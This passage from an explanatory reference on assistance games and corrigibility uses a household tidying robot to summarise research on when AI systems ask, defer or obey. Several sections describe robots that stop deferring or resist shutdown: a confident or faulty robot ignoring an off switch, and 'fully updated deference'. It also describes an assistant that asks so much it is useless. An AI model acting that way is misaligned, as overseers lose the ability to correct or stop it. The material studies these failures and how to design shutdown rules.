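In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to robots that must also do useful work where actions have permanent effects. On average, the robot's reward per step approaches the mentor's while the robot asks for help less and less often. In the same example, the new bound is about 6,600 questions. They describe such bounds as "only barely sublinear" when there are many features, and suggest that data from before deployment could improve them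 considerably.

They also assume that the robot can perfectly measure how similar two situations are. A robot that judged similarity by appearance would apply an answer about a creased receipt to a creased ticket. Its description of each item has to include whatever makes the two different to the owner, such as the date or the band, so the robot needs to know something about her values before it can tell which situations are unfamiliar.

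### Questions about side effects

Sometimes the robot knows its task but not what it may disturb while doing it. Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh studied this problem in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018). Their robot changes only the features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. The limit on unapproved side effects is therefore zero, and the robot asks questions to expand what it may do.

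If the robot can ask only a few questions, it chooses them by minimax regret. For each possible question, it finds the combination of permissions that would leave its plan furthest behind the best plan it could have used. It then asks the question with the smallest worst-case shortfall.

Suppose a robot can score 4 by vacuuming around everything, 7 if it may move a box of records, and 10 if it may roll up the rug. It has time for one question. If it asks about the records, the worst case is that the owner says no but would have let it roll up the rug, so it scores 4 instead of 10. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the owner says no but would have let it move the records, so it scores 4 instead of 7. It should ask about the rug, because the most it can lose is then 3 points rather than 6.

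This calculation needs no prior, so the robot can't go wrong by assuming that the owner is like other people. The calculation also ignores how likely each answer is, so the robot would ask about the rug even if hardly anyone would let it roll one up.

### A box for doubtful items

The ticket payoffs also show when the robot should use the box of doubtful items that the owner checks each week. Suppose a review costs her 0.5, the same as one question, but covers 20 items, or 0.025 each. Boxing a worthless item is worth 0.8 instead of 1, because it stays in the home for up to another week. If she finds everything she values, each boxed item is worth

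(1 − p) × 0.8 − 0.025 = 0.775 − 0.8p.

| Probability she values it | Discard | Box | Ask now | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | +0.90 | +0.77 | +0.50 | 0 | Discard |
| 2% | −0.02 | +0.76 | +0.48 | 0 | Box |
| 30% | −14.30 | +0.54 | +0.20 | 0 | Box |
| 60% | −29.60 | +0.30 | −0.10 | 0 | Box |
| 98% | −48.98 | −0.01 | −0.48 | 0 | Leave |

Putting an item in the box is better than discarding it when p, the chance that the owner values it, is above about 0.45%, and better than leaving it until p reaches about 97%. It is always better than asking immediately. The box also makes the limit on mistakes stricter, because the robot now discards an item directly only if p is below about 1 in 220, instead of 1 in 100. For the 98 candy wrappers, the owner does five reviews instead of answering 98 questions, and the total gain rises from 49 to about 76.

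If the owner overlooks one valued item in ten and the robot then discards it, a boxed item is worth only 0.775 − 5.8p. Asking at once is then better when p is between about 6% and 50%, and above 50% the robot should leave the item alone. The robot could instead keep everything in the box until the owner tells it to discard something. This would protect an overlooked ticket, but the box would fill with wrappers.

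Keeping options open also gives the robot time to find out which questions it needs to ask. In the main example from *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2020), a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy, and it doesn't know which filling she wants. It makes the dough first, since every pie needs it, and asks about the filling when she is available. A robot that had to learn the whole objective before starting would wait for her. A tidying robot could likewise clear the dishes and wrappers before asking about the tickets, and the owner might pick some of them up herself in the meantime.

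An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?*, propose similar behaviour for home assistants, including reversible actions and a question budget set by the user. Their assistant would start asking again when an established pattern stops holding, which is what the household with a new partner needs. They also note that some people have no fixed preference. If an owner keeps some tickets and throws out others depending on her mood, more questions won't produce a rule, and a reversible action is better.

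The robot would learn nothing from a safe default without a review. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a robot that has no mentor but can always decline to act, for a reward of zero. It sees the result of an action only if it takes it. They prove that the robot can learn by acting in fairly familiar situations and declining in the rest, but that no algorithm can guarantee good results if every situation is very unfamiliar. The weekly review avoids this problem because the robot can learn from the owner's decisions about the boxed items without putting a ticket at risk.

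The box protects only things that keep their value for a week. If the ticket is for tonight's concert and the next review is on Thursday, boxing it is as bad as throwing it away. The robot can read the date on the ticket, so it should leave the ticket where the owner will see it or ask her straight away.

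## The case for still deferring when the robot is confident

Nearly every method so far lets the robot stop asking once it is sure enough. But the robot's confidence comes from its model of the owner, and a robot with a bad model can be very sure that a treasured ticket is trash. The owner is safer if the robot still lets her stop it. One way to ensure that it does is to keep it uncertain about her objective, so that it expects to do better when she makes the final decision.

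### Why an uncertain robot gains by deferring

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this idea to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can:

- act at once, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

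A rational person allows the action only if it does her no harm, so waiting is worth U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. This is max(U, 0), which is never less than U and never less than 0. Its average therefore can't be less than what the robot would get by choosing alone:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

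With the ticket payoffs and a free question, deferring is worth 1 − p, where p is again the probability that the owner values the ticket. Discarding is worth 1 − 51p and leaving the ticket is worth 0. Even a robot that is 99.99% sure the ticket is worthless gains 0.005 by deferring instead of discarding.

The argument works only because the owner's decision depends on what the action is worth to her. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting. The argument also requires that asking carry no penalty. With the usual penalty of 0.5, the robot stops asking when p falls below 1%.

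### When the owner makes mistakes

Suppose the question is free but the owner gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the ticket is worthless, she correctly lets the robot discard it 90% of the time. If she values it, she lets the robot discard it by mistake 10% of the time and loses 50. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − p) − 0.1 × 50p = 0.9 − 5.9p.

Discarding the ticket is still worth 1 − 51p. Discarding and asking are worth the same when p is about 0.0022, and below that the robot does better to discard the ticket without asking.

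When p is this low, a robot that was free to ignore the person's answer would treat "keep" as a mistake and throw the ticket away. If p is 0.1%, hearing "keep" raises it to only 0.9%, and discarding remains the best choice until p reaches about 2%.

| How often the owner answers wrongly | Value of deferring | Discards without asking below | Leaves it without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 − p | Never | Never |
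| 1% | 0.99 − 1.49p | 0.02% | 66% |
| 10% | 0.9 − 5.9p | 0.22% | 15% |
| 30% | 0.7 − 15.7p | 0.85% | 4.5% |

Any error rate above zero gives the robot some level of confidence at which it stops deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general version for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × P(override)

S measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and P(override) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. A robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain, and little reason when it is confident and its supervisor is erratic. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is certain that it should drive there safely, and showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

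A designer could make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, so that it defers more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Even rare mistakes by a person can give a robot reason to stop deferring to her. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. The assistant treats every value from −10 to 90 to its user as equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking her first is worth 40.5 on average if she always answers correctly, but less than 40 if more than about 1.2% of her answers are wrong.

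Neth uses the example to distinguish learning from deferring. The assistant can't expect to lose by hearing an answer it is free to ignore, but it could expect to lose by following the answer, which may be wrong. If 2% of her answers are misleading, the assistant would be willing to listen but would book the hotel whatever she said.

The off-switch argument appealed to designers who could not write down the right objective, because it suggested that the robot would defer to people anyway. Neth points out that once people can give misleading answers, deference depends on the robot's prior, which may be as hard to get right as the objective. The robot's willingness to listen also depends on it maximising expected utility and being certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which can take too much computation to do exactly. A robot designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes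 may refuse free information because it could be misled.

An owner's answers can look like mistakes when she is choosing between options she can't compare. She may, for example, have no way to compare keeping a memento with having a clear shelf. If the robot insists on a yes or no, she may say "keep" on Monday and "discard" on Friday. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that such a person will look irrational to a robot that assumes she can always rank her options. The robot then has less reason to defer to her, so it needs a model that allows for options she can't compare.

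### Why a robot that learns should obey less

The off-switch game covers one decision, but a household robot gets better at predicting its owner over time. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step, learns about the person's objective from the orders, and decides whether to follow each one.

A robot with an accurate model provably does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. Always obeying is best only if the person never gives a wrong order. As the robot learns, it gets closer to following an order only when the order is the best action. If a tenth of the person's orders are mistakes, the robot's obedience rate falls towards 90%. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

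The result changes if the robot's list of features is wrong. Suppose the owner has three old concert tickets and room to pin up one. She tells the robot to pin up the middle-priced one, because she went to that concert with her sister. If the robot knows only the prices, it can explain a preference for the cheapest or the most expensive ticket, but no weight on price makes the middle one best. It concludes that she made a mistake and pins up a different one.

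In simulations with ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues found that a robot with missing features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with surplus features obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but still eventually gained as much as possible. They recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few, and erring on the side of obedience. However, the owner has to provide more information before the robot can rule out the surplus features.

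They also proposed a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and tests, for each one, whether an estimate of the person's values based on that order alone would have led it to take the ordered action. With the right features, it nearly always would. If the robot often fails this test, it keeps obeying. In simulations, the check helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

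The check conflicts somewhat with the advice to add features. A robot with 50 irrelevant features can find weights that explain almost any single order, so it may pass the check even if its features leave out sentimental value.

The robot can also pass the check if it misunderstands its own actions. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same. For example, it might have a single action called "put in box" for both the keepsake box and the donation box. It would correctly predict that the owner puts tickets in a box, pass, and then give her tickets away.

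Hadfield-Menell discussed these results on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. He said a robot can decide case by case whether to follow an order if its designers have identified the relevant features well, as they may have for a self-driving car. If they haven't, he said, the robot should defer as a general policy for a long initial period.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that learning eventually removes the reason to defer altogether. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as the institute's response to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, which developed assistance games. It has four steps:

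1. An uncertain robot defers because the person knows something about the objective that it doesn't.
2. The robot can learn this by observing her.
3. Once it has learned everything it can, her veto tells it nothing new, so it has no reason to defer.
4. A robot that expects to reach this point may already count being switched off as a loss, because it expects to do better later.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot believe that the person's behaviour reveals nothing about what she values, because then her veto would reveal nothing either. Ramachandran and Amir proved that if some uncertainty can never be resolved, the robot does best to maximise the average of the objectives it still considers possible. It then behaves as if it had one fixed objective.

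Fully updated deference would be harmless if the robot always ended up with the right objective, but that objective may never have been among the possibilities it considered. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour people prefer.

A robot this confident can be hard to correct. In the ticket example, seeing one ticket thrown away lowered the robot's probability that the owner values tickets to about 3 × 10⁻²³. If the robot assumes that she answers wrongly 10% of the time, each "keep" multiplies the odds that she values them by nine. She would have to say "keep" 22 times in a row before the robot's estimates stopped favoring discarding her tickets.

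Rohin Shah, who led the study with the pie example, replied that a robot that has truly learned the objective need not obey every order, just as good parents don't do everything a toddler demands in a tantrum. He thinks people distrust a fixed objective because they expect it to be wrong, whereas a robot in an assistance game would have strong reasons to keep gathering information until it got the objective right. Hadfield-Menell similarly said on AXRP that a robot wouldn't need an off switch if its designers had set up the inference correctly and it had really resolved its uncertainty.

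Shah also acknowledged that nobody knows how to specify the model correctly, and that even small errors in it might cause a disaster. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree more than they first appear to. A robot needs to defer only if its model is wrong, but a wrong model may also keep it from deferring when it should. The owner can't tell from the robot's confidence whether its model is right, because a robot with a wrong model can be just as sure.

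### More than one round, and questions that cost something

A robot is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) changed three assumptions of the off-switch game and found that each change could make the best-performing robot less corrigible.

The original game ends after one decision, so a robot loses nothing by switching off when its proposal is rejected. In a longer game, it loses the chance to do something else. Suppose the robot proposes throwing out a ticket and the owner tells it to switch off. It learns that she doesn't want the ticket thrown out, but it could still help by collecting the wrappers, so it has a reason to stay on. Freedman and Gleave restore corrigibility by giving her a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without switching the robot off. If she tells the robot to switch off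 when she could have said "wait", it can infer that she doesn't expect it to do anything useful.

Freedman and Gleave also drop the assumption that the person is rational. She is more likely to make mistakes when she has to judge a long plan, so the robot could ask about one small step at a time. But if answering takes time and effort, so many questions become a burden. Freedman and Gleave describe an assistant that asks before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate, which makes it so annoying that it is practically useless. Small steps aren't always easier to judge, either. One reader pointed out that people can't tell whether it is safe to send a particular string of bits over the internet.

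The failures in these examples are fairly mild, because the robots mostly pause or look for more information and are unlikely to carry out the action the person has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Gleave added that he would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, as long as its uncertainty is accurate. An assistant wrongly convinced that he loves vanilla ice cream would still believe it after he asked for chocolate.

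### When the robot knows something the owner doesn't

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the proposed action. In a home, the robot might have found the ticket and read the date, while only the owner knows whether she keeps old tickets. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when each knows something the other doesn't, the best joint strategy may require the robot to act without asking, even if the person is rational and asking is no burden.

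In their example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The code is equally likely to be written for an old or a new operating system. The assistant knows which kind of code it has, and the user knows which system she is running:

| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

Each combination is equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user's best strategy is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code. When the assistant asks, the user also learns that the code is new.

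The robot can always defer without losing anything if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Garber and colleagues found, however, that giving the person more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant of the file example, an assistant always asks when the user knows only the first digit of her system's version. When she knows the full version number, the best strategy is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

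This is good for the user if the payoffs include everything she cares about. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs may leave something out, so a designer might reasonably accept a lower score in return for more deference. They also don't know how common such cases are outside their examples.

### A programming error that no answer can fix

Carey's main example shows what can happen when a robot's objective contains a mistake. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value the risky action has and tells the robot what to do. In 10% of robots, a programming error has reversed a sign, so these robots score the −50 outcome as +54.

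A faulty robot will always choose the risky action, whatever the person says. It meets the bad outcome in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No other case has a payoff above 2, so the average can't be positive whatever the person does. A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty robot is uncertain about the person's objective but not about the faulty formula, and it expects a large gain from carrying on.

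If the designers instead program the robot to stop whenever the person tells it to, she can order the safe action and stop any robot that chooses the risky one. The 90% that work properly earn 1 and the faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9.

Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the robot has serious errors. The rest of the robot must also have no incentive to interfere with it. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown is unreliable, since too large a reward would make it shut down when nobody had asked it to.

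### A rule that confidence can't override

The best argument for a fixed rule is that the robot's confidence doesn't account for the errors in its model. Suppose the robot puts the chance that the owner values a ticket at 0.1%. But there is a 5% chance that its model leaves out whatever makes the ticket matter to her, and in that case she is as likely to value it as not. The real probability is about 2.6%. These are the payoffs if she answers wrongly 10% of the time and each question costs her 0.5:

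| | Discard | Ask and follow the answer |
|---|---|---|
| If the robot's 0.1% is right | +0.95 | +0.39 |
| Allowing for a gap in the model | −0.32 | +0.25 |

The robot would discard the ticket, even though asking would be better. A rule requiring it to ask would be worth having if the chance of such a gap were above about 2.5%.

The designers probably should include this doubt in the robot's belief. But the robot would revise the doubt using the same model. After predicting the owner correctly a thousand times, it might conclude that nothing was missing, even if it had confused the keepsake box with the donation box all along. A fixed rule to defer would still apply after the robot reached that wrong conclusion.

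A robot that gives obedience a large weight will still disobey if it expects to gain enough by doing so. If obeying is worth 1,000 points, an expected gain of 1,001 is enough. Benavoli and colleagues instead give a shutdown instruction *lexical priority*. The robot first compares its options by whether they follow the instruction, and considers the value of the task only to choose between options that are equal in that respect. No expected gain from the task can then outweigh the instruction. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also ranks deference above the task and limits how much the task can be worth.

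Giving a rule absolute priority can make a robot useless if the rule covers risks as well as instructions. Almost any movement has a tiny chance of damaging something the owner values, so a robot that put avoiding such damage above everything else would never move. The rule has to forbid a specific action, such as discarding something without permission.

The rule must also cover only some actions, because a robot that asked about every candy wrapper would still be asking after the 98 answers that satisfied the most cautious robot earlier. For tickets, if the robot is right that the chance of one being valued is 0.1%, the rule leaves the person about 0.55 worse off per ticket. Over 100 tickets that adds up to 55, slightly more than the loss of one valued ticket. The rule is worthwhile only if the person values more than about 1.3% of the tickets that the robot is sure are worthless. That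 is plausible, because even the high-confidence predictions in the data-permissions study were wrong 5.6% of the time.

The rule works best where mistakes are permanent and doing nothing is safe. If the owner wrongly says "keep", she has one more piece of paper on a shelf. But if a toddler presses a button that tells a car to stop in fast traffic, obeying could be dangerous. The rule also doesn't require the robot to obey every order. The robot could always respect a "keep" but question a "discard" that seemed to be a mistake.

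The robot must recognise when the rule applies. If it has to ask before discarding a ticket, it will still throw away a ticket that it mistakes for a receipt. It is safer to require the owner's approval before anything leaves the home, because the robot then only has to recognise when an item is leaving. This covers far more items, but she can approve them together in the weekly box. Even if she overlooks one valued item in ten, the expected loss with the box is about 0.18 per item if the robot's 0.1% estimate is right. That is roughly a third of the loss from asking a separate question.

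## Whether behaviour reveals what a person values

Suppose a robot watches its owner throw away 98 tickets for concerts that are over. The robot's model has no feature for the date of an event, so it can't tell an expired ticket from one for next week. If it starts with the flat prior from the wrapper example, it now puts the probability that she values the next ticket at 1 ÷ (98 + 2), or 1%. The next ticket is for a concert next week, but the robot is 99% sure that this ticket is litter, so it throws it away without asking.

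If the owner complains, the robot records one ticket that she valued. The probability rises to about 2%, and the robot starts asking again. More evidence of the same kind makes the problem worse. After 998 expired tickets, the probability would have been 0.1%, and she would have had to lose ten tickets before the robot asked about one. A robot that recorded dates would have had no record of her dealing with an upcoming ticket. It would still have put the probability that she valued one at 50%, so it would not have thrown this one away.

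If longer observation would eventually correct a robot's errors about what its owner values, the robot could watch for a year and then safely stop asking. Otherwise, the owner needs protection that doesn't depend on the robot's confidence.

### Any objective can explain any behaviour

A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second part a planner, a rule that turns an objective into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the objective and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any objective, some planner connects the two, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the objective is.

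For example, if an owner puts every old ticket in a drawer, all of these explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| To keep her tickets | She does what is best for her |
| To be rid of her tickets | She always does what is worst for her |
| Nothing in particular | She puts tickets in drawers whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She takes the largest immediate reward |

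Watching a person in more situations doesn't help determine what she values, because different explanations of her behaviour can make the same predictions in every situation. Amin and colleagues could tell objectives apart by varying the task, but only because they assumed that the person demonstrates the best policy.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably lead the robot to the first one if simplicity is measured as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it. They use the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses the sign of both parts. The last two are close to the shortest possible, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these contain little else.

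A realistic explanation of a person's behaviour would also have to include the strength of each of her biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the realistic explanation longer than the absurd ones, but they don't prove it. Their result also requires the explanations to be written in a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true explanation is a single character.

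They conclude that the robot needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that no observation can supply. People must share some of these, because they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. One such assumption is the β model from the start of this reference, in which a person usually does what is best for her. A robot can learn a great deal with it, but if the assumption is wrong, what the robot learns may be wrong too.

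The owner's answers are behaviour too, so asking her doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Someone who always said the opposite of what she wanted would tell the robot to keep litter she wanted thrown away. Still, assuming that people usually mean what they say is safer than assuming that everything they do serves their values.

A robot can also assume less about the person and learn her biases as it goes. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built an assistant that starts with a list of possible biases and a prior over them. It suggests actions, and the person decides what to do. They model her as first thinking of an action herself, then switching to the assistant's suggestion if it seems better, with some chance of error. Each response is evidence about both her objective and her biases.

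In simulations of planning a day trip and managing stock, an assistant that only gave advice worked better than one that learned the objective first and then took over. An assistant that inferred the person's biases also did better than one that ignored them. A version that could both advise and act did better still, but gave up some of the safety of letting the person reject bad advice. An assistant that only advises would never throw away a ticket, but its owner would have to consider every suggestion.

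### How wrong the model can be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model changes the inferred objective. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a tiny difference between the model and the person's behaviour can make the squared error in the objective exceed half of its largest possible value. This can happen when the difference occurs at exactly the actions the robot observes.

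They consider this case contrived, and prove a more encouraging result under an extra condition:

average squared error in the objective ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average gap between the model and the person's behaviour

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant c measures how clearly the person's behaviour distinguishes one objective from another. Halving the gap halves the limit on the error. The condition is roughly that making an option more valuable to someone never makes her less likely to choose it. If she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, liking chocolate more shouldn't make her choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

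Hong and colleagues tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the program's model of the players more realistic, the error shrank steadily. But the program had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, which is much easier than inferring what someone values in her home.

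Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a more pessimistic result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Under the standard models of noisy choice, two people can have almost opposite objectives and still behave almost identically. The simplest case is two owners with opposite but very weak preferences, who both choose nearly at random. A robot that confused them would do little harm, because neither cares much about the outcome.

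Errors about how people value the future are more worrying. Suppose an objective gives 990 points for putting a ticket in a drawer and subtracts 1,000 for taking it out the next day. If the owner gives tomorrow's points 99% of the weight of today's, the two cancel. If she gives them 98%, 10 points are left over, which is ten times the value of tidying away a wrapper. A robot that assumes 99% can't tell whether her objective contains such a pair. If both amounts were larger, a smaller error in the assumed weight could leave the same 10 points. This is why, as Skalse and Abate proved, no error in the weight is small enough to be safe for every objective. The same is true of errors about what the person expects her actions to lead to.

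Hong and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the same kind of error partly because they limit the size of any single reward, which rules out huge rewards that cancel out. But with three possible actions, rewards of up to 50, and weights of 98% and 99%, their limit still allows a gap of 15,000 between the model and the person's behaviour, so it rules out almost nothing. Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues' measure of error, because two objectives can be close by that measure and still rank every plan in opposite order.

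A wrong β is a less serious error if the robot knows the person's behaviour completely, because it then changes the scale of the inferred objective but not its ranking of her options. In practice the robot sees only a few choices, so a wrong β can change its conclusion a great deal, as in the earlier drawer example. The scale also matters when the robot compares the value of a ticket with the fixed penalty for asking a question.

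The experiments suggest that better models usually produce better guesses, but the theorems show that a good model doesn't guarantee a good guess, and a robot that throws away irreplaceable things needs that guarantee. Neither analysis covers the expired tickets, because both assume that the person's real objective is among those the robot considers.

### Options the person never had

A robot can also misread a choice because it is wrong about which options the person noticed. The main example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) is a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that thinks she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts.

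A robot that wrongly assumes a shopper saw both packs can become very confident about what she values. Suppose it starts out thinking she is equally likely to be an ordinary shopper, for whom the plain pack is better by 2, or a lover of packaging, for whom the flashy pack is better by 2. With β = 1, an ordinary shopper who had seen both packs would choose the flashy one 12% of the time, and a lover of packaging would choose it 88% of the time. One purchase of the flashy pack moves the robot from 50% to 88% sure that she loves packaging, and three move it to 99.8%. If it had known she saw only the flashy pack, it would have stayed at 50%.

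Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulated grids, where a robot watched a person's route and inferred how much she disliked lava. The error typically did not change how well the robot then performed. When the robot's list left out some of the person's options but included her best one, the robot tended to become overconfident. When the list included options she didn't have, it tended to be underconfident, although a list that is too long can also mislead it, as in the peanuts example. The worst results came when the robot's list only partly overlapped with the person's options and the best option was one she never had. Her choice could then be the worst on the robot's list, in which case the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted.

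A small difference in how people understand a task can cause this kind of error. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because she took "goal" to mean the end of the trip. The robot assumed she had also considered and rejected staying away from both the goal and the lava, so it inferred a badly wrong objective. At home, an owner who doesn't know the robot has set up a keepsake box might leave her tickets in a tray by the door. The robot would then take every ticket in the tray as one she had decided not to keep.

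### People who are still finding out what they like

So far we have assumed that the person knows what she wants. But someone who has just moved house may need to try keeping her tickets in a box, in an album and on the wall before she knows which she prefers.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies the simplest version of this problem. A multi-armed bandit is a choice between several options with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines. In each round, the person suggests an option and the robot takes that option or another. Only the person sees the reward, so the robot has to learn from her suggestions.

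If she already knows which option is best and suggests it most often, the robot can take whichever option she has suggested most. Chan and colleagues proved that its expected total loss then stays finite however long they play. If she is still learning, the same robot can keep choosing a worse option forever. Suppose the box is always worth 0.5 to her, and the album turns out well four times in five, for an average of 0.8. If the first ticket she puts in the album gets creased, she goes back to the box, and the robot infers that she prefers boxes. When she suggests the album again, the robot still uses the box, so she never discovers that the album is better.

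A more helpful robot would sometimes try the other options for her. Chan and colleagues proved that if she most often suggests whatever has worked best so far, a robot can help her settle on the best option in the long run by continuing to try every option, but less and less often. In a version where the robot could act or let her choose, the trained robot first explored for her, then watched what she chose, then used what it had learned.

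They also trained robots to help simulated people over 50 rounds with four options, each of which paid either 0 or 1. The table gives the change in total reward compared with having no robot:

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot knows how she learns | Robot assumes she already knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually repeats what has worked best | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
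| Chooses options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |

In three of the four cases, a robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no robot. A robot with the wrong model of how the person learns could also do harm. In the first row, for instance, only the correct model helped the person.

The people who did best with the robot's help were not the ones who learned best alone. Someone who switches after every failure wastes many rounds on her own, but the robot can always infer from her next suggestion whether the last reward was 0 or 1. With the best possible robot, the pair can do as well as a single player who sees every reward and plays perfectly. But Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people who followed simple rules, and nobody knows which rule, if any, describes a person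 arranging her home.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that such a person's behaviour need not reveal her full preferences, even if she improves until she loses almost nothing per round. She may rarely show how she ranks the options she has rejected. The robot might learn that she likes albums best but not whether she would choose the box or the wall when the album is full. Guarantees about the whole ranking require a stronger assumption, such as that her choices follow the β model. That assumption is a poor fit for someone still learning, because the model requires her to know the exact value of every option.

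### Preferences that change along the way

A robot can also influence what its owner wants. If it clears every ticket off the desk, she may stop collecting them, and the robot will take this as proof that she never cared. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine manipulates someone when it pushes her into situations where her behaviour serves her own objective badly. A robot would need to know her objective to apply this test, so it can't rely on the test while it is still learning what she values.

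Preferences can also form or shift within a single task. *ACCORD* (2026) tested AI agents on 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel-booking tasks with simulated users who had four kinds of preference. These are the scores for the strongest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the tasks it completed, where 1 means that it satisfied every preference of that kind:

| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
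|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, but not mentioned at first | A shoe size | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | A feature the user could do without | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible, so the user must settle for something else | A colour that is out of stock | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Formed when the user learns something new | Wanting carbon-fibre plates after seeing a shoe with them | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent gets some credit even when it fails to satisfy them. Claude satisfied every preference in 25.7% of shopping tasks and 21.0% of travel tasks. In the travel tasks, three of the five models, including Claude, scored lower on impossible preferences than on preferences that form during the task, so these scores don't support *ACCORD*'s claim that the latter are the hardest for all the models.

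Telling the agents to consider their uncertainty before every step made little difference to the stronger models. Claude's overall score, which also counts unfinished tasks, went from 0.711 to 0.715 in shopping and from 0.810 to 0.816 in travel. The oldest model, Llama 3.1 70B, asked so many questions that it completed only 22.5% of travel tasks, down from 95.7%. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

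Direct questions cannot reveal a preference that hasn't formed yet. An owner might say she doesn't keep old tickets, then change her mind when she sees that one has the set list on the back. The robot would have to show her the ticket to find this out. *ACCORD* tests preference changes within one conversation, but a household robot would also face changes over years.

### How a robot can notice that its model is wrong

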